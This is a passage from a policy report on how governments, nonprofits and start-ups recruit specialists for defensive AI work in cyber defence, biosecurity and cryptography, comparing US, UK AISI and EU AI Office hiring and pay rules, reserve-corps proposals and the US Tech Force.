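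Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Willison (2025) attributes the move partly to frustration over getting research published at DeepMind. Carlini went from one frontier lab to another, so the pay gap between labs and public employers can't explain his choice. John Jumper also left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports, and Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, left for OpenAI that month. When labs hire famous researchers from one another, the number of specialists outside the labs doesn't change.

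At least one specialist has moved from a frontier lab to a nonprofit. Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI who led work on tools for refining its Grok models, became president of the Center for AI Safety in June 2026. The centre announced the appointment together with a new Washington institute to connect AI developers with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (CAIS (2026)). Someone who joined a lab early may own enough shares to accept a nonprofit salary, though Kim has not given this as a reason. If many early employees are in that position, rising share prices could eventually lead some wealthy specialists to return to independent work.

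### What is missing in cyber defence

Three frontier labs, Microsoft, Theori, Trail of Bits and several university groups build tools that search source code for flaws. The same issue of tl;dr sec describes how John McIntosh, an enthusiast working alone, used two freely downloadable models to find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had already discovered. His first attempt found it along with 30 false alarms, and one extra filtering step cut these to five. He knew in advance that the flaw was there, which made his task much easier than finding a new one, but the result suggests that outsiders can do useful work with weaker models and careful engineering.

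Fewer developers are building defensive tools for old industrial equipment, or for the small programs inside medical devices and other machines. Manufacturers usually supply those programs as binary code, the form a processor runs, without the readable source, and AI models handle binary code less well. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices for the US health department, and Kim lists binary code among the things his Microsoft group still wants to tackle. A British start-up, RevEng.AI, raised $15 million in May 2026 for a model that analyses binary code. It trained the model alongside the cyber units of several allied governments, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

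A lack of customers is a large part of the problem. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators do not understand how the tools would work on their systems. Some trust their own security staff, and others want the help but can't get permission to accept it. Nighswander called the red tape the biggest limitation so far. His company wants to sell to these operators, so he has a reason to blame them. But DARPA, which has nothing to sell, also had to arrange introductions and brief industry councils, and its efforts to connect the teams with operators are still at an early stage.

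The contest's bonus money fits this account. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. DARPA did not spend the other $570,000. The teams may have lacked time as well as willing partners, so it is unclear how much weak demand contributed.

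Cost affects who can buy these tools. Brunson says a company can spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with a lab's model and get findings of little value. His firm offers an alternative, but his concern about price is plausible for a small water company. The finalists' systems are cheaper to run. The ACTION AI Institute, a research centre at UC Santa Barbara with ties to Shellphish, puts the average cost of finding and repairing a flaw in the contest at about $152. That figure excludes the cost of staff to install a system and act on its results.

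In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter asking technology companies to make AI defences available to infrastructure operators and asking governments to spend more on security (MLex, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks*, 2026). The signatories would gain from that spending, but their request matches what the small firms describe. Regulation could also create customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to handle security flaws in them, and most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027.

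There are also too few people to check repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two general repair agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Experts examined the repairs that passed every automatic test and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were still wrong. Some stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

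Checking Claude Code's 53 repairs took about one person-week, so checking 1,000 at that speed would take one person about 19 weeks. Project maintainers do much of this checking, and many of them are volunteers. Labs that hire machine learning specialists do not take people from this group, so the labs' pay explains little of the shortage of reviewers. Lab hiring is more likely to affect teams that build binary analysis tools, which need both machine learning and rare security skills. No source shows that a project in that field stalled because a lab hired its staff.

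### Biosecurity

Biosecurity has fewer builders than cyber defence, and nonprofits do a larger share of the work. SecureBio, founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, develops ways to detect new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. It also tests what AI models know about dangerous biology. For its Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 with partners including the Center for AI Safety, virologists wrote questions about practical laboratory problems. Experts averaged about 22% on questions from their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Writing such a test takes dozens of virologists but only a few people who know machine learning.

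IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and maintains the Common Mechanism, free software that DNA suppliers can use to screen orders. SecureBio and IBBIS each had a few dozen staff at most in 2025. Another nonprofit, SecureDNA, offers free screening that biologists and cryptographers from several universities designed. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft researcher, led a team that got AI-designed proteins past existing screening software and then helped the software's suppliers improve it.

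Public health agencies run the largest detection systems. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects samples from international travellers, and the UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE programme pools genetic data from hospital patients to spot unusual infections. The European Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, supports wastewater monitoring. These programmes employ laboratory scientists and data analysts, few of whom train large AI models.

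Biosecurity start-ups have raised money from AI investors. Valthos came out of secrecy in October 2025 with $30 million from backers including OpenAI's start-up fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund. It builds software to identify biological threats and speed up the response to them. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, previously worked on life sciences at the data company Palantir. A month later, Red Queen Bio announced a $15 million round led by OpenAI. It wants to use AI to predict biological threats and prepare treatments before they appear. Its founders came from Helix Nano, a biotechnology company. Labs therefore fund some independent biosecurity work while also competing for the people who do it.

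Frontier labs probably compete less for most biologists than for machine learning engineers. A lab needs some virologists to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but it does not need hundreds to train the next model. Competition should be strongest for people who can build models of biological systems. The extreme case is Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and later moved to Anthropic. One laureate's move between two labs is weak evidence about an ordinary scientist at IBBIS, though, and the labs do not publish how many biologists they employ.

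A machine learning engineer who turns down a lab can usually find another well-paid software job, but a newly qualified biologist is often comparing an offer with postdoctoral pay. A nonprofit therefore need not come close to matching lab pay to recruit the biologist, and start-ups such as Valthos can also offer equity. Defensive employers lose this advantage with people who know both fields, though there is no published count of how many of them have left biosecurity over pay.

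DNA screening tools already have developers, and two of the tools are free. The main weakness is demand, because a supplier that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose orders to one that does not. The 2024 US rules covered only buyers with federal research funding, and a May 2025 executive order called for their replacement. Britain's October 2024 guidance was voluntary. More engineers at IBBIS would improve the software but could not make a reluctant supplier install it.

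Fewer developers work on early detection and on treatments prepared in advance, and a lack of funding seems to explain this better than competition for talent. Hardly anyone except a government will pay to watch for a disease that has not appeared or to stockpile a treatment for it. The shortage of people who know both biology and machine learning may slow all of this work, and higher pay would probably help, but the evidence for this comes from interviews and inferences from salaries. There is no public record of a biosecurity tool being delayed because a frontier lab hired the person who would have built it.

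### Cryptography as a test case

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and records secret and proves who sent them. Universities and intelligence agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), have long had experts in the field. If frontier labs can now find weaknesses in cryptography before those experts do, they probably can in fields with fewer experts in universities and government.

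In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on two algorithms (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering for use once quantum computers can break today's signatures. The other was a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result endangered a system in use. According to CyberScoop, the model found the HAWK weakness while working with a human researcher. The weakness halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to be twice as long to give the same protection.

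Outside cryptographers remain important for judging such results. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key for a weakened version of HAWK. An improved attack on AES, however, may be far too slow to run. A computer can check a formal proof that the attack works, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out.

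More serious weaknesses came to light on 2 December 2026, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems (WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*). The agency had reportedly already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the NSA (HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). Axios reported that the request also went to Google and that it was unclear who had complied, according to the Turkish article *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*.

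OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement saying they had found the weaknesses independently, reported them promptly to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They appeared to be continuing the research, arguing that slowing it "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)).

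The episode shows that the labs now have some of the ability to discover such weaknesses. The NSA may have known of some of them already, since it keeps its own discoveries secret, but its public reaction suggests that the companies told it something important. Government agencies still have experts who can assess the results, even if the companies reached them first. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, publicly called the discovery new and valid.

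No one has shown that the researchers involved left the NSA or a university for more money, so it would be a stretch to blame the pay gap for this. The labs had their own unreleased models and the computing power to run them for long periods. With the same access, the NSA's existing cryptographers might have found the weaknesses, whereas higher pay alone might not have been enough. According to Axios, the agency does examine some unreleased models, but how much its cryptographers can do with them is not public.

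The defensive tool in this case already exists. In 2024, NIST published its first full standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers, after an open contest with contributions from university and company cryptographers in several countries. The labs say their new findings do not affect these standards. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection. American and British authorities want organisations to finish the change by the start of 2031, and the internet company Cloudflare has moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. Much of the remaining work is finding and replacing old encryption in products and networks, which requires network engineers, equipment makers and customers willing to pay for the upgrade.

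## Can special hiring and pay rules help governments compete?

Special hiring and pay rules have worked best so far in Britain. UK AISI can appoint technical staff without open competition and pays them about twice the normal civil service salary for their grade. Similar rules have achieved less in the United States. A special pay system for government cyber experts has brought in a few hundred people instead of the expected 2,000, and CISA paid a retention bonus to nearly half its staff before the Trump administration ended the program. The EU AI Office mostly uses ordinary contract grades, and some of its senior technical posts stayed empty for months.

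### The American rules

A US agency hiring an AI specialist faces a slow procedure and a low pay ceiling. Agencies can use several legal powers, known as hiring authorities, to appoint people outside the ordinary procedure or pay scale, but most of these powers change only the procedure.

The baseline is an open competition for a post paid on the General Schedule. The agency rates and ranks applicants and gives preference to veterans. The highest salary on the schedule was $197,200 in May 2026, judging by the pay range in a DHS Office of Inspector General job notice, *Supervisory Auditor (Performance) Job* (2026). Most of the hiring times in the table come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which compared several hiring authorities for use in an emergency.

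| Rule | What it waives | Who qualifies | Pay ceiling | Usual time to hire | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule with open competition | Nothing | US citizens who meet the posted requirements | $197,200 (2026) | Months | Slow, with low pay |
| Direct-hire authority | Rating, ranking and veterans' preference | Applicants in occupations short of candidates | The agency's ordinary ceiling | Shorter than an open competition | Does not raise pay |
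| Schedule A | Competitive examination | Varies by category; most accept company staff | $197,200 (2026) | Three to six months, perhaps weeks in an emergency | Short time limits in many categories |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Competitive examination | Recognised experts from any employer | About $163,000 (2025) | Potentially short, but internal reviews add time | Cannot do the regular staff's work |
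| Special government employee status | Some conflict of interest rules | Appointees who expect to work at most 130 days a year | Depends on the appointment; an outside salary can continue | Not a way of hiring | Still bars work that affects the appointee's own wealth |
| NIST's pay-for-performance system | The General Schedule's fixed grades and steps | NIST staff, including those at its AI testing centre | Same as the General Schedule | Depends on the hiring route | No room above the ceiling |
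| Cyber Talent Management System | Open competition and General Schedule pay | Cyber specialists who pass the department's tests | $255,800, or $332,100 in rare cases (2021) | Six months for the first hire | Few hires |

NIST uses direct-hire authority for occupations where it has a severe shortage of candidates. One CAISI notice advertised a technical post on the team that assesses frontier models. Every applicant who met the minimum requirements was referred to the selecting official, who did not have to rank them. Only experience counted towards those requirements, so a self-taught researcher could qualify as easily as someone with a doctorate.

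The notice also had drawbacks for someone leaving a lab. A recruit might have to serve a one-year trial, and the job would then end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person served the public interest. The appointment could last up to four years without a new competition. A specialist who gave up unvested shares for this post would take a risk that few lab jobs carry.

NIST's pay-for-performance system groups General Schedule grades into a few wide pay bands and ties raises to results instead of length of service. Managers can therefore offer strong recruits a higher starting salary than the usual steps would allow. The system doesn't raise the maximum salary, so it helps most with junior and mid-career staff.

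Schedule A is a list of job categories for which OPM lets agencies hire without the usual competition. Appointments for a "critical hiring need" last 30 days and can be extended once for another 30. University teachers can be hired for up to 130 working days a year, and people in fellowships or industry exchanges for up to four years. OPM can add a category for AI specialists without asking Congress, but their pay would follow the General Schedule.

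Experts and consultants can come from any employer, including a frontier lab. Their 2025 pay limit is about $32,000 below the ceiling for regular staff because it excludes the supplement for expensive cities. They can also waive government pay and stay on their employer's payroll. But they cannot fill in for missing staff or do regular employees' work, so an evaluation team can't use them as extra evaluators. Agencies have used the power sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had nine unpaid experts in the 2021 financial year.

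An agency can give special government employee status to someone it has already appointed. The person may work for the government on at most 130 days in any 365 and can keep drawing a salary from an outside employer, which the law forbids for almost all other federal staff. If that employer is an AI lab, it can speed up the vesting of the person's RSUs so that they can sell the shares before starting. But the person is still barred from work that affects their own wealth or their outside employer's finances. An Anthropic engineer who kept her job there but sold all her shares would still need a waiver to work on a matter that directly affected the company's finances.

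### The Cyber Talent Management System

Congress authorised the Cyber Talent Management System in 2014 so that DHS could set its own pay for cyber specialists. DHS launched it in 2021, promising salaries competitive with the private sector, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System Rule Advances New DHS Cybersecurity Service*. That year, DHS could ordinarily pay up to $255,800, the vice-president's salary, and up to $332,100 in exceptional cases. The higher limit is close to METR's top technical salary of $340,000. Unusually for a government agency, DHS could legally offer cash pay within the range of a lab's European offices, although it could not offer shares.

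The system also replaced the usual review of CVs with tests. According to a 2026 job notice from DHS, applicants for technical posts first complete a questionnaire about their work style and a simulation of everyday work problems, neither of which requires knowledge of cybersecurity. They then sit a supervised technical exam at a test centre. The two stages take about four hours in total, and applicants do not need a degree.

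Applicants who pass the tests enter a talent pool for up to a year, where managers can pick them for an interview. Someone can therefore pass every test and never hear about a job. Those who are selected after an interview get a tentative offer, then a background investigation, then a final offer. This process may suit a student looking for a federal career, but a machine learning engineer with other offers has little reason to wait.

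The DHS cyber hiring programme had brought in few people by June 2024. DHS had made 345 offers and employed 189 people through it, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). The other 156 may have declined, left, or still been waiting for a clearance. At about six people a month, DHS would need more than 25 years to reach 2,000 hires. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief information officer, admitted to Congress that the department could have made better use of the programme. The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

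The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later found that the total was still several hundred, far short of the 2,000 DHS had estimated. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* lists the reasons the watchdog gave for the department's trouble hiring cyber, IT and AI workers: inconsistent practices across its agencies, lower pay than in the private sector, and complicated clearance requirements.

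The pay gap persisted, which is surprising given the programme's high pay ceilings. Few recruits probably earned close to those ceilings, since managers still need the budget to offer that much. Candidates' pay demands did not cause the seven-year gap between authorisation and launch. CISA still planned in November 2025 to use the system for both junior staff and experienced people from industry, according to the memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained.

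### CISA's retention incentive

CISA also paid extra to people it already employed. Groups of staff with qualifying duties received a further 10% of their salary, and individuals with unusual skills received 20 to 25%, according to MeriTalk. The agency spent more than $138 million on these payments from the 2020 to the 2024 financial year, or about $28 million a year.

In September 2025 the inspector general published an audit that criticised almost every part of the programme. It identified 240 recipients in support offices, such as external affairs and workforce engagement, whose work did not directly relate to cybersecurity. It also found that 348 people had received $1.4 million in back payments they were not entitled to. The Record's *DHS inspector general* explains that the auditors could not trace the rest of the spending because CISA's personnel office kept no record of recipients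 and their payments.

The published figures don't establish MeriTalk's conclusion that most of the money had not gone to the right people. The improper back payments come to about 1% of the total, or roughly $4,000 per person. If about 1,600 people, half of the staff at the start of 2025, received the incentive, the 240 in support offices were about 15% of recipients. Because records are missing, it is impossible to say how many of the others had skills that a private employer would have paid more for.

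CISA employees disagreed about who deserved the bonus. Several told Cybersecurity Dive that people who write strategy or warn the public about ransomware need to understand cybersecurity, even if they never take apart malicious software. Another said the programme "has been abused by people not associated with cyber". Both views are reasonable, because the rules did not specify whether the bonus was for knowledge of cybersecurity or for skills that were hard to replace. Only a bonus for hard-to-replace skills helps an agency keep specialists who could leave for a lab.

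Spreading $28 million among 1,600 people also kept the bonuses small, at an average of about $17,000 a year. The same sum would have given 300 specialists about $92,000 each. It would have raised the pay of 100 specialists at the 2025 federal ceiling to about $471,000, more than the $422,000 at the top of the ordinary range in the labs' European offices. CISA could not have done this because its rules capped bonuses at 25%, even for individuals. But a modest agency budget can match lab salaries for a small group, provided somebody can identify that group.

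CISA agreed to tighten the programme and expected to finish the work by the end of summer 2026. But in December 2025 the Trump administration moved to end the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). The memo promising market rates to new recruits had come out about a month earlier. An analyst who had stayed through the layoffs could lose a tenth of her salary while the agency advertised higher pay for newcomers.

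Several employees had told Cybersecurity Dive that the bonus was a big part of why they were still at CISA. That is a reason to expect departures, but the department's funding lapsed soon afterwards and staff missed full pay, so people who left in early 2026 may have left for either reason.

### How UK AISI recruits and pays

British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts through fair and open competition. It allows exceptions for urgent needs, and departments usually arrange these exceptions one appointment at a time. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, that the people it wanted to hire expected to start work about a week after applying.

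The Commission responded with "class approvals", which give a department permission to make several exceptional appointments under agreed conditions before it knows whom it will appoint (Civil Service Commission, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, 2025). The conditions for UK AISI covered the type of role and how it chose people, including technical interviews.

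At first UK AISI could appoint only a small number of people this way. It reported regularly to the Civil Service Commission, which then raised the limit and has since offered the approach to other organisations. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) presents this as a success, but it describes the Commission's own scheme and gives no figures for appointment times before and after the change.

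UK AISI raises pay by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. Its job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* listed a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the highest level, for a total of £145,000. The level below had the same base salary and a smaller allowance, so the department could raise pay without changing the normal scale. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance, so the contribution at the highest level equals about 14% of the £145,000.

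The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a maximum salary of £145,000 for staff below senior leadership, which it converts to about $195,000. That is $20,000 more than the top technical salary in the European comparison by Gardhouse and colleagues, perhaps because they used an older pay scale or a different exchange rate. Using the newer figure would slightly narrow the pay gap with the labs.

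By August 2025, less than two years after its launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 employees, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It now reports more than 100 technical staff. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, which CAISI cannot do. Its *Careers* page lists no open technical research posts, so its growth may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of candidates.

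There seems to be no official figure for how long these specialists stay at AISI. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and the law lets departments make exceptional appointments to get specialist skills for a fixed period. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI as a research director in April 2024, later became chief scientist, and announced his departure about two years after he started. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives family reasons for leaving and says he will start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yarin Gal, another research director, has also left.

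Two departures are weak evidence of a retention problem, especially since Irving is moving to another independent employer. But UK AISI seems worried about keeping people. In 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and retention, which it described as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The job includes developing "non-standard" rewards, so the allowance may no longer be enough.

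Joining government can cost people more than any allowance could make up. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice expensive but right. He could presumably afford it more easily than a young engineer whose only wealth is unvested shares.

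### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office recruits many of its specialists as contract staff, on fixed terms and EU pay scales. A July 2026 call (European Commission, 2026) offered posts in function groups III and IV, the two highest grades for contract staff. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The legal category, "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", is an unappealing label for people who may have to assess the most advanced AI models.

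Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Recent job adverts offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. The office had hired some strong technical people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford University and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

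Pay was only one of the explanations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and helps fund Transformer's publisher, said that candidates took other jobs during a hiring process that lasted several months. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI policy at the think tank Interface, said that European specialists often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

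UK AISI also started with more money, £100 million compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Staff have moved in both directions, which suggests the two bodies compete for the same small group of people, and UK AISI offers higher pay and faster hiring decisions.

### Did speed or pay do more?

The American federal pay ceiling of $197,200 is almost the same as UK AISI's maximum of $195,000, so NIST's AI testing centre could match UK AISI's top pay without any new pay rule. UK AISI's larger staff must come from other advantages: more money for posts, faster hiring, wider nationality rules and early access to models from the leading companies. The Cyber Talent Management System also suggests that raising the pay ceiling is not enough, because DHS had a much higher ceiling and still hired slowly.

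Pay still matters up to a point. Without the allowance, UK AISI's top specialists would earn £68,770 (about $92,000), less than 40% of the lowest senior technical salary in the labs' European offices. Few experienced people would accept that. A public employer probably has to pay enough for a comfortable life in its city. Beyond that, speed and interesting work probably attract more people than another modest raise would. The AI Office may not yet pay enough, given how few senior people it has found.

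This interpretation is based on a handful of organisations that differ in many ways. Nobody has raised pay and shortened hiring separately at the same agency to see which brought in more specialists. It also applies to teams of about 100. An agency that needed 400 would have to attract people who care more about money, so pay could matter more.

Special rules also have no effect when managers don't use them. Another American programme lets federal cyber staff spend time at other agencies. As of May 2026, agencies had approved eight of 634 applicants, according to HSToday's *GAO*. OPM has in effect suspended the programme because too few agencies took part. Pay cannot explain this result, since the specialists were willing to take part.

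The British rules also reached specialists more reliably than CISA's. UK AISI pays the allowance to people in technical posts who have passed technical interviews. CISA based its group bonus on job descriptions, and the definition of a qualifying job became broad. The Cyber Talent Management System tested individual skills, but in cybersecurity generally, and its recruits went to the department's IT office, the disaster agency FEMA and CISA. The inspector general's figures do not show how many of them could build or evaluate AI tools.

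Targeting special hiring and pay rules requires staff who can recognise a good machine learning researcher. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that federal hiring managers often lack that knowledge, particularly when the candidate has no advanced degree. Its interviewees also described hiring teams as understaffed even in normal times. A few technically trained recruiters might help more than another hiring authority and would cost less.

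### What higher pay does inside an agency

UK AISI's allowance creates large pay differences between colleagues on similar civil service grades. A Level 4 technical specialist has a base salary of £42,495 but gets £85,000 to £95,000 with the allowance, according to AISI. The person AISI sought to lead its pay work and help design the allowance would earn £44,620, about half as much.

Pay gaps between government staff are easier to defend when the higher-paid person could earn far more elsewhere. The American government already accepts this argument for some groups. Its veterans' hospitals pay doctors on a separate scale, and its bank regulators set their own salaries. The argument is weaker when support staff also receive the extra money, as the CISA dispute shows. But an evaluation team depends on lawyers, recruiters and security officers, who may leave if they are excluded and feel undervalued.

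Matching the labs' pay would widen the differences much further. A specialist on $422,000, the top of the labs' ordinary European range, would earn more than the US president, whose salary is $400,000. If only new recruits received that amount, an evaluator who had joined NIST two years earlier would earn less than half as much as a new colleague, and could reasonably resign and reapply. NIST's AI testing centre can afford roughly 40 people. Raising all their salaries from the 2025 federal ceiling to $422,000 would cost about an extra $9 million a year, nearly the centre's whole budget, not counting any substitute for the labs' shares.

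A smaller pay supplement for a few hard-to-fill posts is easier to sustain. A biologist who can train models might receive one, while a general software engineer, who is easier to replace, might not. The agency would have to publish its criteria and review them each year, which CISA failed to do. It would also have to accept that some excellent employees would not qualify.

### A new authority and a reserve corps

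In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a new hiring authority and a national reserve of AI experts, both mainly for emergencies such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure.

Congress would create the new authority, which would exempt AI security specialists from the ordinary competitive hiring and pay rules. Congress often writes such exemptions in a sentence or two. A 2022 law, for example, let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. Congress could limit the number of posts or set an expiry date. If Congress did not act, OPM could create a Schedule A category, but that would not allow higher pay.

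Agencies already have many hiring authorities that they barely use, so a new one might go unused too. The Institute concedes that managers often prefer the procedure they know, but argues that an authority written for a single purpose would be the obvious choice because managers would no longer have to compare half a dozen imperfect ones. The Cyber Talent Management System weakens that argument, since DHS also had an authority for a specific purpose and took seven years to put it into use. But DHS built its own tests, career levels and pay structure, and a short exemption would require none of these. A trial with 25 posts at NIST's testing centre would show whether simplicity helps, if Congress also funded the posts.

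The reserve corps would be a list of experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres who kept their normal jobs. The government would give them security clearances in advance and call them up when it needed them. They would work as special government employees for up to 130 days a year, with job protections like those of military reservists. During a call-up they would receive federal pay, and their employers could also keep paying them.

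This would remove much of the pay problem for individuals, because an OpenAI engineer could serve for three weeks without losing her salary or her place in the vesting schedule. The direct cost would also be low. At the 2025 pay ceiling, a working day costs about $750, so 100 reservists serving 20 days each would cost about $1.5 million, excluding clearances, training and the office that would run the corps.

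The main practical objection is that employers would hold on to their experts in a crisis. A lab whose own model had been stolen would want to keep its security team, and universities sometimes resist releasing staff even with plenty of notice. The Institute suggests job protections, tax incentives and public recognition for employers that take part. These might persuade a university but would do little to persuade a lab fighting an attack.

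Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A reservist with Anthropic shares might know the most about a failure in an Anthropic model but be legally barred from working on it. Agencies could keep these reservists away from certain information and decisions, or prepare waivers in advance. Both measures require ethics lawyers to know each reservist's holdings before the emergency, and waivers would weaken the protection against officials favouring their own employers.

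The choice of host agency for a reserve also matters. Several lab researchers told the Institute they would be less likely to join one run by DHS, because they dislike its bureaucracy and object to some of its work. The White House would offer more prestige but less operational experience, and a new president could drop the programme. The Department of Energy has many scientists but isn't an emergency agency, while NIST has relevant expertise but little spare capacity. Former officials also warned that civilian reserves tend to become confused about who is in charge. The Institute recommends perhaps two joint exercises a year, possibly alongside AI conferences reservists would attend anyway.

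Governments could also get some of the expertise they need through contracts. An agency can keep a firm's experts on retainer, get them security clearances in advance and pay only for the hours they work, much as FEMA arranges supplies before a disaster. The firm sets their salaries, so the federal pay ceiling doesn't apply, and their shares in the firm cause fewer legal problems than they would if the experts joined the government. But the agency needs enough expertise of its own to judge the results, and contractors may not make decisions reserved for officials.

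A reserve would do much less for everyday defensive work. Even if all 100 reservists served the full 130 days, they would provide about as much labour as 50 full-time staff, and the Institute expects them to serve for days or weeks. Such short service could help an agency examine a compromised model, but it would not keep DNA screening software up to date or test every new model before release, because those tasks need the same people throughout the year.

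## Do fellowships bring people into defensive work?

A fellowship gives an agency or research group the same person for months or years, which suits everyday defensive work better than a reserve that serves for a few days. Fellowships attract many applicants. The US Digital Corps, a government programme that publishes results, keeps most of its graduates in public service. But few government fellowship places are in defensive AI work, and no programme seems to have compared its fellows' careers with those of similar people who just missed a place.

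Some fellowships place technologists in government. Others train researchers, usually under a mentor who already works on AI safety. A few try to move biologists and security engineers into AI, or into policy posts where they can influence it. A fellowship can achieve its aim without helping defensive AI work. For example, an engineer placed in government might spend two years improving a passport website.

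### The US Tech Force

The largest test so far is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It aimed to recruit 1,000 people for its first cohort, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. It drew more than 10,000 applications, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. The pay is $150,000 to $200,000 a year, with the top slightly above UK AISI's maximum, so the government can make a respectable offer to people with little experience.

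OPM recruits the candidates but does not employ most of them. It advertises the jobs, runs a technical test and interviews, and sends agencies lists of people who passed. Several agencies can hire from the same list, so candidates do not have to start again with each one. In FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a former White House budget official considers shared lists the right kind of tool for the government. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that the agencies then interview, hire and pay the fellows and choose their projects. About 30 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to provide support such as training and mentors, and to nominate some of their own managers for temporary service.

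LawAI, a think tank, reported that OPM wanted a pilot group by spring 2026 and the full 1,000 by September. Hiring was much slower.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates on OPM's lists | Hired | Started work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Just over 700 | Some offers made | Unclear |
| May | Not published | About 200 | About 10 |
| June | 911 | About 250 | 60 to 100 |
| 17 November | Not published | Not published | About 500 |

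The April figures come from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* and the May figures from its *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The June candidate count comes from *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* by OPM's director, Kupor (2026). An OPM spokeswoman gave Federal News Network the June hiring figures for *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The November count comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 80 people a month have started since June. At that rate the programme would reach 1,000 in about May 2027.

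In June, OPM had about four times as many people on its lists as agencies had hired, so a shortage of candidates does not explain the delay. Agencies appoint the fellows under Schedule A, but fellows still need background checks and sometimes a security clearance. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that getting recruits started takes too long. The housing department did not begin background checks on its choices until May, after reworking its hiring process. Its chief information officer said he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could.

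Kupor's memo asked agencies to remove delays in confirming funds, arranging interview panels and starting security checks. In August Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud approval programme, FedRAMP, wrote publicly that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave. That reaction may discourage other managers from describing what delays their hiring.

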